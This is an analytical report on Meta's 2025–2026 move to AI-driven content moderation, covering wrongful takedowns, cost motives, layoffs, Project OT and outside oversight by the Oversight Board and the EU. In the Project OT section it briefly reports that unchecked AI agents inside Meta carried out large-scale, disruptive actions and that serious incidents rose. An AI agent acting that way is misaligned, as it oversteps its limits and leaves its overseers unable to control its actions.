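Meta's automated systems also made some conspicuous errors with political accounts in autumn 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes cases involving a US protest coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and Brazil's president.

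On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes at the height of a day of action meant to encourage early voting. Stone, the Meta spokesman, first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that Meta's security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that "automated protections" had wrongly acted against the account.

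Neither explanation involves a judgement about what No Kings had written, so even a language model that classified every post correctly might not have prevented the suspension. The case is weak evidence against the new models, but it shows a limit of the reconciling argument, because some of Meta's worst mistakes come from systems that assess behaviour rather than content. Classifying posts more accurately won't fix those mistakes.

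In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta's automatic translation had turned comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into ones calling him the "future president". The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that, in internal messages, Meta staff had acknowledged restrictions on Lula's accounts.

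Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign later said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

Meta proposed 17 measures to Brazil's electoral court, including having a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Most users who lose an account can't expect a person to look at it that quickly. When a mistake could influence an election and the court was threatening daily fines of about $98,000, Meta offered more human review, as it had in January 2025.

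### Could Meta start searching for lesser violations again?

If Meta stopped searching for bullying and insults only because its tools made too many mistakes, better tools should make it reconsider. In March 2026 it neither promised to resume these searches nor ruled them out. Meta described the new systems mainly as a way to find "severe content violations like scams and illegal content", but it also expected to expand AI enforcement to more policy areas.

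Meta already appears to be using AI beyond the priority list. In its figures for the first half of 2026, it credited language models with closing "enforcement gaps" on adult nudity, which is neither a scam nor, in most places, illegal. The sexual solicitation test in March also concerned adults. Meta did not say whether the models found more nudity by searching for it or by handling user reports better, so this isn't proof of a return to broad scanning.

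Meta also kept searching for some violations outside the list. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on online information, notes that in the second quarter of 2025 Meta took down more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts for violent and graphic content, 97% of which it found proactively. Meta's narrower enforcement affected bullying, hateful conduct and incitement much more than graphic videos. Enforcement in those first three categories also causes the most political trouble.

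Cost need not stop Meta from using language models to check posts. At the price Majumdar and colleagues paid, checking everything people post would cost around $10 billion a year. If cheap classifiers picked out the most suspicious 1% of posts and a language model checked only those, the bill would be about $100 million a year, a small sum for a company with revenue of $201 billion in 2025.

The remaining obstacles are accuracy and whether Meta wants to do it. Zuckerberg's case for the 2025 changes was partly about accuracy and partly about free expression. A more accurate model would remove the objection that Meta deletes too many harmless posts, but not the objection that a company should not go looking for insults in the first place.

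More likely, AI will answer more user reports in the short run. In December 2025 Meta said the new models would improve its review "across reports". If someone reported a photo of a former classmate with an insulting caption, a model could read the report and the caption immediately, instead of the report waiting low in a queue. That would help people who report posts, but not those who never see what others are sharing about them.

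### The cost explanation

People familiar with Meta's plans told the Financial Times that AI moderation could save billions of dollars a year. According to heise, they suggested that Meta was pushing the change mainly to help pay for its enormous investments in AI. Meta denies this. The Decoder reports that the company pointed to the quality of enforcement instead, citing its test results.

The estimated savings of $2 billion a year are hard to reconcile with the number of reviewers, which Avadhanula and colleagues put at around 15,000 at the end of 2021. To save that much by replacing all of them, Meta would have to be spending about $133,000 a year on each, which seems like a lot for work it largely outsources. Either Meta now pays for many more reviewers, or the savings estimate includes other costs, such as customer support or its own staff.

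The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) reports that Meta plans to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure in 2026. Even $2 billion in savings would cover only about 1.5% of that. But Meta still has good reason to look for savings everywhere, because analysts expect this spending to consume all the cash its operations generate in 2026, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

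### Vendor cuts

Meta's suppliers began cutting jobs well before the March announcement.

| Employer | Date | Jobs | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telus, Barcelona | 2025 | 2,062 cut | Content moderation |
| Covalen, Dublin | Late 2025 | 300 cut, after a warning that 400 were at risk | Moderation and AI training services |
| Contractor in Kenya | February 2026 | Over 1,000 lost | AI annotation |
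| Covalen, Dublin | April 2026 | 720 at risk | Over 500 in AI annotation; the rest in moderation, quality analysis and management |

The Barcelona cuts are the clearest loss of moderators. The Canadian firm Telus cited the end of its contract with Meta as the reason for cutting 2,062 jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). That is about a seventh of the number of reviewers Avadhanula and colleagues counted in 2021. Telus agreed a redundancy package with the main unions, but in September 2026 a smaller union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, alleging that they were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of those affected had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

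These cuts came too early for the language models of 2026 to explain them easily. They fit the cost explanation, but they also fit the 2025 changes, because people have less to review when software flags fewer posts. A company whose systems began flagging half as many posts could lay off many of its reviewers without automating any decisions. Meta could also have moved the work to another supplier. The end of one contract doesn't show which of these happened.

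The Dublin cuts fit the 2026 plan better, but many of the roles were not in moderation. The Journal reported that more than 500 of the 720 roles at risk in April were in AI annotation (labelling data or checking answers to train AI models). That leaves at most about 220 in moderation, quality analysis and management combined. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that records large job cuts, links the restructuring to Meta's strategy of relying less on third-party suppliers. An organiser for the workers' union told RTÉ that people had expected further cuts, but the scale and short notice had "enraged" many members.

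The Kenyan workers were also annotators. Cutting annotators saves money, but it is an odd way to prepare for AI moderation if Meta needs many new labels to train and check its models. Meta may have enough labels from other sources, want more specialised annotators or have moved the work in-house. The Kenyan and Irish annotators may also have worked mostly on chatbots rather than moderation.

Bloomberg names Accenture as one of the companies whose moderators Meta has used, but doesn't report how many jobs Accenture will lose.

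### Cuts at Meta itself

In May 2026, Meta also cut about 8,000 of its own staff, or 10%. Two days earlier, it had announced in an internal memo that 7,000 others would move to new AI-related jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Eurofound's *Meta, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports an expected drop in Meta's Irish workforce from around 1,800 to just under 1,500. Meta has not said how many of the people it cut worked on content enforcement. But a smaller workforce is hard to reconcile with its March promise to strengthen its internal workforce as it relied less on vendors, unless Meta protected the content enforcement teams or moved people into them.

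The May cuts stemmed from a more ambitious plan. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in August, describes Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, which Zuckerberg and his senior team drew up in January 2026. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise it.

Meta executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with rounds of layoffs in May and November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Reuters could not establish why. By then, employees were in open revolt, and Meta's own data suggested that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were not raising productivity as much as the company had hoped.

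According to The Next Web, code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose only 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose 40%. An internal post in April said unchecked agents were carrying out "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In July, Zuckerberg told staff that the technology had not accelerated as he expected, though he still predicted benefits within three to six months.

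Meta confirmed that it had considered cuts of up to 60%, but said this applied only to certain teams, which it declined to name, and that the scenarios always allowed for moving people to other jobs. It described Project OT as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data for AI.

This is useful but indirect evidence about Meta's motive. Meta acknowledged that saving money was one reason for replacing employees' work with AI in the same months as it planned to replace reviewers, and it would be surprising if cost mattered for the rest of the company but not for moderation. However, nothing published shows that Project OT included content enforcement.

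The coding evidence is weaker evidence about whether AI moderation will work. Deciding whether a post breaks a written rule is a much narrower task than building a new feature, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. But the code figures are still a reason not to confuse activity with results. The share of review requests that AI handles also measures activity, and it would rise just as fast if the decisions were poor.

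The episode also affects how much to trust Meta's denials. In March, Meta dismissed a Reuters report of large layoffs as speculative. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026), which summarized the report, noted that Meta had not yet decided the size or date of the cuts, so "speculative" was defensible. But the first cuts came two months later, at half the reported size, and Meta eventually confirmed that it had studied much deeper ones.

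### Automated risk reviews

Meta had begun replacing human judgement with AI elsewhere in 2025. Teams of people used to check whether new features and algorithm changes might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content before Meta released them. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported in May 2025 that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team must then verify that it has met the requirements. People review a project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks for a review.

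Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing them, while people still handled new and complex issues. Internal documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and the spread of violent content and falsehoods. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that some self-assessments of this kind had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

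The case for the 2025 content changes was that Meta was wrongly removing posts, which does not apply to risk reviews, where people check new products. Meta changed those reviews to simplify decisions and release updates faster. Employees learned of the new process not long after Meta ended fact-checking and loosened its hate speech rules, so Meta was privately preparing to reduce human checks on its products while publicly promising more of them on removals. The 2026 move to AI therefore looks more like Meta extending an existing practice to moderation than a change of mind.

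### What would tell the explanations apart?

Meta could be motivated by both accuracy and cost, since either would be a reason to use a model that is better and cheaper than a human reviewer. Some of Meta's choices are hard to explain by cost alone. For example, an AI that reduces views of scam ads also reduces Meta's income from those ads, though it may help Meta avoid fines.

Other choices are harder to explain by accuracy alone. By June, according to the Financial Times, Meta aimed to have AI handle more than 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of the year. But Meta had promised in March to automate only after a model passed its tests, and it can't be sure in advance when that will happen. The goal might be a forecast based on good early results, but if it is a deadline, it puts pressure on the people who run the tests.

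The motives lead to different decisions for the languages and rules where people still do better than models. If Meta cares most about accuracy, it should keep paying reviewers for that work, however expensive they are. If it cares most about cost, it will automate that work too once average accuracy looks acceptable. Error rates for people and models in each language, and the dates when Meta reduced human review there, would show which it did and whether it ended vendor contracts before or after its models had passed the tests for that work.

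It would also help if Meta published how many people handled appeals in 2024, before it promised to add more, and how many do so now. If it has spent some of the savings on appeals and on reviewers who know less widely spoken languages, its claim to be improving enforcement becomes much more believable. So far, employees' descriptions of "skeleton teams" to The Guardian suggest the opposite, but they gave no totals.

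The strongest evidence for Meta's account would be a case in which it gave up savings, for example by keeping human reviewers for Arabic hate speech because a cheaper model had failed its tests.

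## Who outside Meta can check its claims?

Several outside bodies can check some of Meta's claims about its enforcement, but none has published a test of its new AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers because it can demand information and fine the company. The Oversight Board has had confidential access to the AI system, but depends on Meta for it. Everyone else relies mostly on what Meta publishes.

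| Who | What they can see | What they can force Meta to do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Meta's answers to its questions, and the AI system in confidence | Remove or restore individual posts |
| European Commission | Information it requests from Meta, and complaints from national regulators | Keep binding commitments, and pay fines |
| EU dispute bodies | The individual decisions that users bring to them | Nothing, as their rulings are not binding |
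| UK parliamentary committee | Meta's written answers | Nothing about enforcement |
| Approved researchers | Public posts, through a Meta tool | Nothing directly |

### The Board's view of the AI system

The Board's co-chairs responded within days of the March 2026 announcement. Aswad and colleagues thought the models could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and find violations on a scale that people can't manage. They also warned about bias, invented answers and crises that develop faster than Meta can adjust its systems. Their broadest concern was language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights at the core of those decisions. They had asked Meta to publish test results, and they also wanted regular audits of the models' actual performance. Meta has since published averages, but no results for particular cultures or conflict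 zones.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (1 October 2026) announced a research project that will draw on "early, confidential access" to Meta's deployment of the system. The Board asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and reviewers, when a person should take over a case, and how to test and audit the models.

This is the best access any outside body is known to have had to the new system. But the Board plans to write guidance for the whole industry, so its report may not include a verdict on Meta's accuracy. Confidentiality could also keep the most useful numbers out of the report.

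That had already happened with Community Notes, the user-written corrections that replaced fact-checking in the US. Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded the programme. It gave the Board some figures in confidence, including the number of notes and the average time raters took to reach agreement, but the detailed data was not yet available. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, therefore offers no empirical analysis of how well the programme works.

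The Board instead recommended initially leaving out several kinds of country:

- repressive states, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' privacy
- countries with a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks
- countries in a crisis or a long conflict
- countries with persistent obstacles to internet access

It also urged caution where a society has several overlapping divisions. The notes system on X, which the Board used as a guide, is based on the assumption that people disagree along a single division. In a country also divided by religion, language and caste, two political camps from the same majority could agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the software would count their agreement as a sign of the note's quality.

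The Board asked Meta to share its criteria for choosing countries every six months, with evidence of how it had applied them. Meta accepted the request "in part" in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026). It said it intended to update the Board and that its criteria "may include a risk matrix", but did not commit to the six-month schedule.

### A first case about a disabled account

*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) is the Oversight Board's first decision on a disabled account. Meta had permanently banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers whose posts included two of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban. But Meta had reviewed the two threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

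The Board also found Meta's published rules hard to follow. One page said that a user may be barred from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and another said after ten strikes. When Instagram accounts break the content rules, Meta blocks them from broadcasting live for increasingly long periods and eventually disables them, but it does not suspend them temporarily. Meta had restricted this account ten times. The Board doubted that the penalty has much effect on people who rarely broadcast live.

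This case can't show how often Meta bans people wrongly, because Meta chose it and the ban was justified. People who have lost their accounts cannot appeal to the Board under its current charter. More than 750 people, including some who had lost accounts, sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

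The Board called these accounts anecdotal, but sensibly pointed out that an appeal achieves little if the same automated process reviews the same information again. Many of the experiences probably predate Meta's March promise that humans would decide such appeals.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for the industry, including that platforms should publish how many accounts they disable, under which rule, and whether for one serious violation or many smaller ones. The Board wanted to be able to break these numbers down by region and language.

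### How much the Board can make Meta do

The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts are binding. For example, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a September 2026 ruling, required Meta to take down a deepfake of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Such rulings can expose a bad decision or an unclear rule, but they are almost no use for estimating error rates, because the Board rules on a handful of posts and Meta makes tens of millions of wrongful removals a quarter.

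The Oversight Board's broader recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly. According to Turner, Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the recommendations.

Meta can close a recommendation after following only part of it, so that share may overstate its compliance. The Board once asked for the number of account restrictions worldwide, by region and country. Meta marked this request "complete" in an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025 because it now publishes such data for EU countries.

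The same appendix closes a recommendation about the Meta Content Library, which lets approved researchers study public posts. The Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of users said the library let them carry on their research. Meta listed improvements to the tool and said it would give no further updates, but did not report a survey result. Meta was still assessing whether it could compare Community Notes with fact-checking, which the Board had asked it to do in April 2025.

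Meta also pays for the Board. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the company added an undisclosed sum in May, after committing in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years. The Board's findings still have value, because the money goes through a trust and the Board regularly rules against Meta. But the Board has no independent way to obtain data if Meta refuses to provide it.

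### Error rates in the EU

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report twice a year on how accurate their automated moderation is and how many people they have moderating content in each official EU language.

Meta's 4.1% overturn rate for the EU in the first half of 2025 doesn't show that it was more accurate there than globally, because the rate leaves out mistakes that Meta never reversed. Its global precision later that year implied that roughly one removal in ten was wrong.

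Facebook's EU data shows that appeals led Meta to restore only 3.3% of the ordinary items it had removed in that half-year. If 10% of the removals were wrong, as they were worldwide, appeals corrected at most a third of the mistakes.

The breakdown by language is more informative than the average. If nearly all of the Maltese Facebook posts that Meta restored were harmless, its automated actions on Maltese Facebook posts had a precision of at most about 75%, far below the global figure.

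The EU rate will also become harder to interpret as language models replace reviewers, because it covers only automated actions. Suppose software makes 1,000 easy removals and Meta reverses 40, while people make 200 difficult ones and Meta reverses another 40. If a model then takes over the difficult cases and Meta reverses only 30 of them, total reversals fall from 80 to 70, but the automated rate rises from 4% to nearly 6%. Readers could mistake this improvement for a decline unless Meta also reports how often it reverses human decisions.

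The staffing numbers don't measure accuracy either, but comparing them over several reports could reveal where Meta is replacing people. If the number of Maltese-language reviewers fell while reversals of decisions on Maltese content rose, that would be a clear warning. The reporting duty doesn't cover languages such as Arabic and Hindi, which are not official in the EU. Meta publishes some information about moderation staff and their language skills for Türkiye, so it could presumably do the same for other countries.

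### Reporting tools and appeals

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data, had made it too hard to report illegal content, and had not let users challenge its decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* adds that the reporting tools used "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage people, and that users could not explain their appeals or attach evidence.

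On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's proposed changes to its reporting and appeal tools legally binding. It gave Meta four months to introduce them (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

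The text box could matter a lot for AI moderation, because a user could explain that a threat was a line from a video game or that a slur was reclaimed, and a model or reviewer could take that into account. The two-click reporting tool will help less with insults, because it is for illegal content and many insults are legal.

Easier appeals could also make Meta's error rate look worse. If more people appeal and give good reasons, Meta will reverse more decisions even if its first decisions are as accurate as before. Comparisons of error rates before and after spring 2027, when the new tools are due, will need to allow for this.

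Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and notes that they don't solve problems such as unjustified account bans. The announced commitments also don't address the October finding on researchers' access to data, the one that matters most for checking Meta's claims.

EU users who disagree with Meta's final answer can go to an out-of-court dispute body. Under Article 21 of the Act, national regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. The bodies can rule that Meta was wrong but can't force it to restore a post.

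The share of Meta's decisions that these bodies overturn is a useful check on its appeals process, but it doesn't measure the error rate of enforcement as a whole. People mostly bring cases they feel strongly about, after Meta has already had a chance to correct itself. A body might also rule for a user by default because Meta did not supply the disputed post, which would reflect poor cooperation, not poor judgement. These bodies could therefore overturn 50% of the decisions they review even if 90% of Meta's enforcement actions were correct.

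### What the Commission can uncover

The European Commission's preliminary findings on scam ads, published on 3 December 2026, show how much more a regulator can check. The Commission used Meta's replies to its requests for information, outside evidence, and complaints to regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

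These findings don't directly contradict Meta's March claim that AI had cut views of scams and other seriously harmful ads by 7%, because a 7% fall would still leave billions of views. But the Commission's suggested remedies include better training and more resources for human reviewers of scam ads, which is in some tension with Meta's plan to rely on fewer reviewers.

Meta can still respond. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. The Commission may have enough data to test Meta's claims, but the public has learned only that there were "millions" of ads and "billions" of views, which is too little for anyone else to test them.

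### Less frequent reports

Meta published its global enforcement figures every quarter until the end of 2025 and now publishes them twice a year. It attributed the change to growing regulatory requirements and said it wanted to match the timing of its twice-yearly EU reports.

That is a plausible administrative reason, but nothing in the EU's schedule prevents a company from publishing more often. The change also came just as Meta began replacing its enforcement systems. In 2025 Meta published its second-quarter data in August, while news coverage of its data for the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter with the new AI, appeared in October. Meta still gives many figures by quarter, so the change delays the data more than it reduces the detail. If a new model made a serious mistake in January, outsiders might not see it in the figures until autumn.

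More data also helps only if it is accurate. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report, updated in June 2026, lists over 21,000 ads removed in Germany in the second half of 2025, but over 23,000 removed there for misinformation and a few related violations, even though the second number should be part of the first. For Estonia, the total is over 700 and thement for those violations is over 2,700. Meta may have entered some totals under the wrong countries. Outsiders can notice such errors only because the EU report breaks its figures down by country.

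### No prevalence figure for misinformation

In spring 2026 the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Meta how common misinformation was on its platforms. Meta (2026) replied that it could not provide prevalence figures "in the same way" as for bullying and other content that breaks its rules.

The share of views that go to false claims is hard to measure. Meta allows most false claims, so people labeling a sample would have no rule to apply, and checking a claim can take hours. But in countries where Meta still works with fact-checkers, it could estimate the share of views that go to posts the fact-checkers have rated false. This narrower figure would leave out false claims that nobody had checked, but it would be better than no figure.

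Meta instead pointed the committee to its count of fake Facebook accounts and the six covert influence networks in its latest threat report. Neither shows how much misinformation people see, because many real people spread false claims and many fake accounts never do. Meta says it targets such networks for their behaviour, whatever they post.

Without a measure of how many falsehoods Americans saw before and after Meta ended fact-checking in the US in 2025, nobody can tell whether they now see more.

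### Data that would test the March claims

Most of Meta's March 2026 results would be fairly easy to check with the right data.

| Claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| AI catches twice as much sexual solicitation with over 60% fewer mistakes | The AI's and the reviewers' decisions on the same random posts, with independent labels |
| It stops 5,000 more scam attempts a day | An estimate of all such attempts, and the number of harmless items it blocked |
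| People see 7% fewer seriously harmful ads | Views over the same dates by similar users with and without the AI |
| Reports of impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | The number of fake accounts before and after, and of genuine fan accounts removed |
| It covers languages spoken by 98% of people online | Missed violations and mistakes in each language |

An outsider would also need to know which model made the decisions and when, because Meta has since changed models. The most important numbers on accounts are how many Meta disabled, how many it restored, and how many appeals a person decided.

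An auditor would not need enormous samples. Suppose reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong. The auditor would need roughly 8,000 decisions from the model and 8,000 from reviewers to have an 80% chance of confirming that the model makes 13% fewer mistakes, the average Meta has cited since June. Checking whether the model makes twice as many mistakes as reviewers in a particular language would take only about 200 decisions from each. Covering all 24 official EU languages would take fewer than 10,000 decisions in total.

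Testing for missed violations would require larger samples, drawn from everything people see, not just posts that someone has flagged. Auditors could protect privacy in either test by labeling the posts inside Meta's systems and publishing only the counts.
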